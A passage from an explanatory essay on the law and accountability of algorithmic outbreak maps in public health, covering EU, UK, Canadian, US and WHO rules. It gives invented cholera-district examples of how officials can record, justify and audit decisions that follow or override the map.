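| Ranking of districts for next season's vaccination campaign | Probably not | No emergency, and no check on an individual's eligibility |
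| Software that checks who is eligible for a screening invitation | Yes | One of the Commission's examples |
| Software that scores the health risk of arriving travellers | Yes | On the list |
| Points formula written entirely by people, such as the cholera index | Probably outside the Act | The Act's definition of AI leaves out such rules |

The second row matters most for an authority with response teams. A tool can become high-risk as soon as it recommends where to send them, even if an official must still approve every team. Labelling the tool "for decision support only" would not change this. The rules have two awkward results. An authority could avoid the duties on high-risk tools by deleting the recommendations and leaving the manager to work out the same list from the colours. Stanford's vaccine formula, in the last row, would probably have fallen outside the Act despite the harm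 it did.

A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. But EU guidance on medical software (MDCG 2019-11) excludes tools that only aggregate population data or serve epidemiological studies, so a district map is unlikely to be high-risk for that reason either.

The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could still change. The draft came out on 19 May, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, expects the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators will probably follow the Commission.

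The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. A system already in use before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. An authority that starts using a high-risk dispatch tool in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the oversight duties apply.

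If an ordinary outbreak map uses AI, the authority using it does have one duty now, which is to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. Under the Omnibus, it doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Britain, Canada, the United States and WHO

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. If an official clicks "approve" without reading, the decision may therefore still count as solely automated. The Act permits more automated decisions than before, provided that people can learn about them, contest them and get a human to intervene, but it keeps tighter limits for health data. Parliament didn't define how much reading makes involvement meaningful, though ministers can make regulations about it. Like Article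 22, the rule protects individuals whose data is processed, so it doesn't protect a district as a whole.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a government policy, not a statute, that binds federal departments. Departments must publish an impact assessment that places each system at one of four levels, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. The directive is broader than Article 22 because it covers tools that help officials decide as well as those that replace them. However, it applies only to administrative decisions, those affecting somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, so it may not cover the choice of districts for a campaign. It also doesn't bind the provinces, which run most public health services.

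In April 2025, the White House budget office instructed federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to test, monitor and provide human oversight of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on, among other things, human health and safety. This definition covers an outbreak map more clearly than the European rules do, because it doesn't depend on whether the AI uses personal data. The memorandum might well apply if the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention relied mainly on a model's ranking to decide where to send teams, but it wouldn't apply to a state health department that did the same.

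WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) covers disease surveillance and outbreak response, and recommends that people stay in control of health systems and medical decisions. It is the most relevant source on this subject, but it is not legally binding.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover a district map? |
|---|---|---|
| UK law on delegation and fettering | Binding law | Yes, if an official has a discretion |
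| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding law | Rarely |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding law, not yet applicable | Perhaps, if it recommends where to send emergency teams |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Binding law | Rarely |
| Canada's directive | Binding policy for federal departments | Uncertain |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Binding instruction to federal agencies | Possibly |
| WHO guidance | Advice | Yes |

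### From the supplier to the minister

A court can cancel a decision, a regulator can fine an organisation, and an injured person can sometimes win compensation. These consequences usually fall on the authority rather than the manager who read the map. The AI Act's duties also bind organisations, and each EU country decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies. The law therefore rarely settles who inside the authority should answer for what, so the authority has to decide this itself, preferably before anything goes wrong. It could reasonably make each person answerable for what they control.

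| Person | Controls | Should answer for, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The software, its manual and its updates | Hiding a known fault |
| Modeller | The data, the method and the estimates | Treating missing reports as zeros without telling anyone |
| Programme manager | How the map and the local evidence become a proposal | Ignoring a district officer's letter that she had time to read |
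| Responsible official | The decision and the reasons for it | Signing without asking how often the map is wrong |
| Minister | The budget, the staff and the adoption of the tool | Relying on a review that nobody had time to do |

One person can have several of these roles. In the invented District 14 case, the minister was also the responsible official.

Suppose a district has a cholera outbreak but no response team, because the software counted clinics that sent no reports as clinics without cholera. If the supplier had found this fault in another country and told no one, most of the blame belongs to the supplier. If the manual explained the fault and the modeller never passed the warning on, the modeller bears more of the blame. If everyone knew about the fault, and the minister had cut the staff who used to phone clinics that didn't report, an inquiry should start with her. Several people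 may each have failed completely in their own role, so the modeller's mistake doesn't make the minister's less serious.

Legal accountability is much harder to work out when a supplier refuses to explain its product. Before signing the contract, the authority should therefore secure the right to inspect the model, see its error rates and be told about faults found elsewhere.

New EU product liability rules will let people injured by defective software claim compensation from its maker, if the software is released on or after 9 December 2026. The rules exclude free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, probably including many university models. A resident would also have to show that the defect caused her illness, which is difficult when a team might not have stopped the outbreak anyway.

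When many people contribute to a tool, WHO's guidance suggests a simpler approach in which everyone who helped develop and deploy it shares responsibility for harm, whether or not anyone can prove fault. This could get compensation to injured people faster, and it gives every contributor a reason to be careful. But it is a poor basis for discipline, because a clerk who enters reports has far less power to prevent harm than a minister does.

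### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that blame tends to fall on the person nearest the machine, even if that person had only limited control over it. She compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person who takes the blame protects the technology.

A clear example is from 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on a safety driver to step in. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but she also took blame that belonged partly to the people who designed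 her job.

A programme manager could easily end up in the same position. Official B did well to catch 5 of the map's 8 wrong flags, but her name would also be on the 3 she missed. An inquiry into one of those would quickly find that she had the file and the power to override the flag, but it would have to look further to learn that she had 12 minutes for each district.

The natural reply is that a named person must still answer to the public, because otherwise nobody has much reason to fix the fault. Officials hold power over other people's lives, and their job includes explaining how they use it.

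I think both Elish and her critics are right, because answering for a decision is different from deserving punishment for it. The responsible official should explain what went wrong and fix it, even if she was not at fault. Punishment should depend on what a person knew and could have changed. British ministers have worked with a similar distinction since 1954, when the agriculture minister resigned over his officials' handling of farmland at Crichel Down. The Home Secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, then told Parliament that a minister need not defend something an official did without his knowledge and against his wishes, but must still account to Parliament for it.

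A public notice should name someone who can change the tool, the threshold or the number of people who check it. England's Chief Medical Officer could do this for QCovid. Naming only a manager who can do no more than accept or reject flags would shield the people with more control.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which concerned welfare payments rather than health, is a rare case in which an inquiry traced responsibility to senior decision-makers. Software spread people's annual income evenly across the year and used the averages to claim that the government had overpaid them. Zerilli and colleagues call it "the clearest international example of how not to automate public functions". The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In its 2023 report, a royal commission criticised ministers and senior officials by name, and it referred some individuals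 for possible civil or criminal action. It could do this largely because it had the power to demand the departments' emails, briefing notes and legal advice, which showed who had received warnings and when.

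## How can an authority document that a human made the decision?

Most people who question a decision can't demand an authority's emails, as the Robodebt inquiry could, so they depend on what the authority wrote down at the time. Those records should show an outsider that someone with the power to decide considered the case, could have chosen otherwise, and had reasons beyond the tool's output.

A signature or a ticked box marked "human in the loop" doesn't show that a human made the decision. An official can provide either without opening the file, or in good faith while mistaken about how much they contributed. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes how Britain's data protection regulator spoke with 30 employers about hiring. The regulator concluded that many of those who automate recruitment were probably relying on decisions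 with no meaningful human involvement, and that employers were unaware of this.

The authority needs a document from before the decision that gives the official the power to make it. The official should also list the options she really had, to show that she could have chosen otherwise. If a donor pays only for teams in flagged districts, she should write that down, because the donor's rule then determined the choice.

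The official's recorded reasons should include information that wasn't among the model's inputs. If she considers only the rainfall and case counts that the model has already processed, she is repeating its calculation. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises guidance from July 2025 under which human assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those outside the algorithm's inputs. The guidance covers decisions about individuals, but the idea also works for decisions about districts.

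An authority can keep one document that describes the tool, another that authorises people to decide, and a short record of each decision. This is easier than putting everything on one form, which would make officials retype the tool's error rates for every district.

### The tool's description

The description should cover the tool's purpose, the uses the authority has ruled out, the data, the error rates and the owner. The invented cholera map might have this one, a year after the ban on untreated water in District 14:

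> The cholera map estimates each district's chance of an outbreak from June to September. Programme staff use it to help choose where to send 20 response teams. Nobody may use it to close a market, refuse a travel permit or judge a health officer's work. It uses clinic reports, rainfall and population, but not water tests, and it counts a clinic that sends no reports as a clinic with no cases. Over the last two seasons, 23 of the 40 flagged districts had outbreaks, and 15 outbreaks happened in unflagged districts. Esther Moyo, director of surveillance, owns the map and answers for this description. This is version 3.2, dated 1 May 2027.

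The list of excluded uses matters because people start using tools for new purposes. If software started refusing travel permits to people from dark districts, an auditor could see at once from the list that nobody had approved this. The sentence about missing reports is embarrassing to publish, and Moyo should fix the fault, but until she does, everyone who uses the map needs to know about it. Publishing the sentence also means an inquiry can later establish that they had the chance to know.

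Error rates go out of date. NHS England's *Accident and emergency admissions forecasting tool FDP product privacy notice* describes a dashboard that forecasts emergency admissions one to three weeks ahead and shows planners how close its recent forecasts were to the actual numbers. Results for a cholera map come in once a season, so its owner could update the error rates each year. She should keep the old versions, because people should judge a decision made in June by the description available in June.

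### The authorisation

The second document states who may decide and who may suspend the tool. In the earlier example the minister chose where the teams went. Suppose she now passes that choice to her programme manager, as the law allows her to:

> From 1 May to 31 October 2027, Joseph Banda, cholera programme manager, decides which districts receive the 20 response teams. He may depart from the cholera map without asking anyone. Lydia Tembo decides when he is away. Esther Moyo, Joseph Banda or Lydia Tembo may suspend the map at once if they find an error in its data, and must tell me within a day. While the map is suspended, Joseph Banda will choose districts from last year's cases and calls to district health officers.
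>
> Amina Yusuf, health minister, 28 April 2027

Moyo shouldn't be the only person who can suspend the map, because she owns it and may be slow to admit that it has failed. The last sentence gives Banda a fallback. Without one, he might keep using a map he knows is wrong.

### The record of an override

This season the map flags District 14 but not District 37. Then Banda learns that clinics in District 37 have stopped reporting, and he moves a team there from District 14. His complete record looks like this:

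| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the last team go to District 14 or District 37? |
| Options | Send it to 14. Send it to 37. Send a nurse to 37 to look, and decide on Monday. The other 19 teams have already left, and we have no reserve. |
| Tool and data | Cholera map, version 3.2, issued 2 June, with clinic reports up to 23 May. |
| Output as displayed | District 14: dark with stripes, 20th, 34% (18–50%). District 37: pale, 71st, 4% (1–9%). Picture of the screen attached. |
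| My view before I saw the map | Entered 1 June, 16:10. Most worried about Districts 3, 8, 22, 58 and 90. No particular concern about 14 or 37. |
| Other evidence | Ruth Mwale, health officer for District 37, phoned on 3 June. Five of her seven clinics have sent no reports since 10 May, when the clerk who sent them left. I rang two of the five. They have seen 17 patients with severe watery diarrhoea this week and would normally expect two or three. No laboratory results yet. In District 14 every clinic is reporting, with no suspected cases for three weeks, and a chlorinated water supply opened in March. |
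| Decision | The team goes to District 37 tomorrow. District 14 gets no team for now. |
| Reasons for following or overriding the map | Override. The 4% for District 37 counts missing reports as zeros, so I gave it no weight. The patients may not have cholera, but I put the chance of an outbreak above 50%. Waiting until Monday would cost three days. District 14 has the lowest estimate of the 20 flagged districts, and the model doesn't know about its new water supply. |
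| Decided by | Joseph Banda, cholera programme manager, 4 June 2027, 11:40. |
| Review | 11 June, or sooner if tests in 37 are negative or 14 reports two suspected cases. |

The missing reports alone wouldn't have justified the move, because they made the 4% worthless but weren't evidence that District 37 had cholera. About one district in five has an outbreak in a typical season, so with no other information Banda should have put District 37 at roughly 20%, still below the 34% for District 14. His calls to the two clinics gave him the evidence he needed to justify the move. An auditor can see that he made the calls, and can ring Mwale and the clinics to check.

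Banda hadn't thought of District 37 at all before he saw the map. That is slightly unflattering, which makes the rest of his account easier to believe. It also shows that he changed his mind because of a phone call and wasn't looking for an excuse to help a district he already favoured.

### Agreement needs reasons too

The same morning, Banda left a team in District 52, which the map ranks 6th. He could have written "I have reviewed the output and agree with the assessment." That sentence would fit any of the 20 flagged districts, so it tells an outsider nothing about this one. A useful record needn't be much longer:

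> District 52 keeps its team. The map (version 3.2, with reports up to 23 May) shades the district dark and ranks it 6th, at 71%. On 1 June, before I saw the map, I had no particular concern about the district. The hospital register lists 12 suspected cases since 17 May, from four villages, and I checked that no patient appears twice. A charity is already treating patients there, which is a reason not to send a team, but it leaves on 12 June. I could have sent the team to District 61, which ranks 21st, but its hospital has no suspected cases. I followed the map because the register supports it and the charity is leaving. This decision is due for review on 18 June. Signed by Joseph Banda, cholera programme manager, 4 June 2027, 10:15.

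If officials gave reasons only for overrides, they would leave no explanation for their commission errors, in which they followed a wrong flag. Official A, who followed 7 wrong flags, would have no written reasons to show an inquiry into why she sent those teams. She would have written reasons only for the one flag she correctly rejected.

Sometimes an official has no information beyond the map. Banda might then write, "I know nothing else about this district and followed the map because 23 of its last 40 flags were right." That is a respectable reason for sending a team, and recording it is far more useful than inventing a phone call. But Banda relied only on the map, so the authority shouldn't claim that human review added anything in that district. If 15 of the 20 records look like this, the tool is choosing most of the districts.

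Banda also agrees with the map whenever he leaves an unflagged district without a team. He can't write 80 explanations, but he can write one for all of them: "I asked all 80 health officers whether anything unusual was happening. Sixty-six replied, and I followed up three reports. I have not heard from the other 14." Readers can then see which part of the country nobody checked.

### What public registers show

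Some governments already publish documents about the algorithms they use. These documents are valuable, but they describe tools, so an authority would be wrong to offer one as proof that a person made a particular decision.

Britain's main instrument is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for describing a tool to the public. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is mandatory for government departments and for arm's-length bodies that provide public services or deal directly with the public. Under the guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a record covers the tool's owner, its place in the decision, the training and review that staff carry out, its performance and its risks. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information.

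The guidance includes a fictional council whose software recommends about 3,000 school places a year. Staff check the results and can override them, a director approves the list, and the council counts overrides and successful appeals. A parent would learn that staff can overrule the software, but not whether anyone considered her child. The counts would still be useful, because if staff had overridden none of the 3,000 recommendations, she would have good reason to ask how carefully they checked.

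In its entry for QCovid, the Department of Health and Social Care names Phil Harper as the senior responsible owner during delivery and reports that users completed 2,180 assessments with the clinical tool in the first three months of 2022. The department also lists the hazard that poor coding in medical records could wrongly put someone over a threshold in the shielding programme. But it doesn't give the two thresholds, state that the Chief Medical Officer adopted them, or report how often clinicians disagreed with a result. The clinical tool doesn't keep data on individual patients, which protects their privacy but means that only a clinician's own notes could show what she thought of a score.

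The entry most like a ranking of districts is the Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme*, which describes software that predicts which new food businesses are most likely to break hygiene rules, so that councils can inspect those first. The entry names a senior owner, but the Food Standards Agency's *Developing an AI-based proof of concept that prioritises businesses* explains that the agency decided not to put the tool into live use, so the owner had no live decisions to answer for.

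The register also has gaps. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* counted over 70 records by May 2025. In mid-2026 the search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, let readers filter by 37 organisations, including the health department and NHS England. The UK Health Security Agency, which handles outbreaks in England, was not among them. It may have had no tool that the standard covers, or may not have published a record yet.

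Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments complete when they start to design a system and again before they launch it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The published results include the name of the senior official responsible for the programme. Because departments finish the assessment before the system goes live, it can't contain evidence about decisions that people later make with the system.

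The scoring can also remove the requirement that a human make the final decision. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points. A project with 90 points scores 53%, which puts it at the third of four impact levels, where a human must make the final decision. But a department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points for reducing risks, which takes 62 points, deducts 15% from its risk score. The project then scores 45% and falls to the second level, where decisions need no direct human involvement. Some of the points for reducing risks are for audit trails and reasons that the system itself produces. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which on the risk questions is the one that indicates the least risk.

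The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which requires the assessment, comes closer to a decision record. For higher-impact systems, a department that refuses someone a benefit or service must explain the refusal to them. It must describe the system's role and output and justify the decision, including the main factors behind it. This tells the person much more about their case than a register would, though a department could meet the requirement with reasons written by software.

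Canada also has a register, which covered over 400 systems at 42 institutions when it opened (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Like the British one, it lists systems, including some still in early research.

| Document | When officials write it | What an outsider learns about one decision |
|---|---|---|
| UK transparency record | When a tool is in a pilot or in use | Who owns the tool and how staff normally review its output |
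| Canada's impact assessment | At the design stage and before launch | Nothing, because nobody has made the decision yet |
| Explanation under Canada's directive | With a refusal | The tool's role and the main factors |
| Decision record | When the official decides | Who decided, on what evidence and why |

### Boilerplate and records written afterwards

No form can prove that somebody thought about a case. An official who never opened the file can still write "I considered local evidence", even after the outbreak. Campbell warns that ethical guidelines and oversight bodies for AI don't necessarily change what happens in practice, and the same could easily be true of a new form.

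The best way for an authority to prevent boilerplate reasons is to ask for facts that somebody else can confirm. An auditor can check "Ruth Mwale phoned on 3 June" with one call, whereas "I spoke to the district" is hard to check. An auditor can also swap the district names in two records. If both records still make sense, the reasons are probably boilerplate.

Automatic time stamps make it harder to backdate a record. The software can hide the map until the official has entered her first view, and save every later change as a new entry without erasing the old one. Time stamps might have shown when Stanford's leaders learned that their vaccine list was faulty. In Lombardy, a saved copy of the data would have shown which figures the minister had when he signed the order.

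But a time stamp shows only when somebody typed the words. An official may have seen the map on a colleague's screen before she entered her first view, or she may enter the same five districts every season. The authority can spot this repetition by reading several years of entries together.

Using software to write the record creates a newer problem, because a language model can invent a convincing reason for a decision. In Healthbeat's *How AI can help strengthen emergency response to public health threats*, Jay Varma, a former incident manager, suggests that AI could take notes at emergency meetings, extract the decisions and draft reports. This could save a great deal of work, and Varma insists that a skilled person must review the text. But an official who approves a drafted reason without thinking is just rubber-stamping the record instead of the map. Software should fill in the time,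 the tool's version, the date of the data and a screenshot, and the official should write or dictate her own reasons.

### Records in an emergency

Writing records also takes time away from making decisions. If a full record takes 10 of the manager's 12 minutes for each flagged district, she has two minutes left to examine the district. Varma recalls that in large emergencies managers may meet as often as every eight hours, seven days a week.

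Yet people most need a record during an emergency. Varma points out that meeting notes help incoming staff take over from those who are leaving, and often become the official account of the response. A manager who arrives at midnight needs to know that District 14 has no team and why.

A short form is a reasonable compromise. The official writes what she decided and the best evidence for and against it, and the software adds the rest. If this takes two minutes, she still has ten to consider the district itself. The form should not delay a team that has to leave at once, so in that case she can dictate a voice note while the drivers load the truck. She should use the same form whether she follows the map or overrides it, so that neither choice means more paperwork.

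She can complete the other fields within 48 hours, under a separate date. Usually nobody knows by then how things will turn out in the district, so she is less tempted to improve her reasons. The separate date matters because people easily confuse what they knew on Friday with what they learned on Sunday. If she misses the deadline, the authority should leave the fields blank, which is more honest than filling them in neatly three months later.

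### Checking the records

An authority can check a random sample of records instead of every one. A small sample will usually reveal repeated falsification but often miss a single false record. Suppose a manager has invented a phone call in 5 of her 20 records. An auditor who checks 5 at random has about an 81% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. If the manager invented only one call, the chance falls to 25%.

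The auditor should sample from all the decisions, including those that followed the map, and should work for neither the manager nor the map's owner. He can call the people the manager named and compare her figures with the hospital register. He should also ask her something the form didn't cover, such as why she chose District 14 to lose its team rather than the district ranked 19th. Someone who considered the case can usually answer if the auditor asks within a week or two.

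Campbell recommends comparing a model's predictions with what happened and holding a review after each emergency. An authority can do the same for its officials, but one outcome is weak evidence of how well an official decides. If the patients in District 37 turn out to have food poisoning, Banda's decision was still sensible given what he knew. Even several seasons of outcomes may not show whether his swaps help. Suppose he makes three swaps a season for five seasons, and 8 of the 15 districts that gained a team have outbreaks, compared with 4 of the 15 that lost one. The swaps would look useful, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

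A team may prevent an outbreak, so it should also report what it finds on arrival, such as the number of patients and the state of the wells.

The comparison becomes more useful if several authorities pool their records and group the overrides by reason. They might find that swaps based on missing reports usually reach outbreaks, while swaps based on a general feeling about a district do not. Managers would then know which kind of doubt to act on, and modellers would know to change how the map treats missing reports so that nobody has to override it for that reason again.
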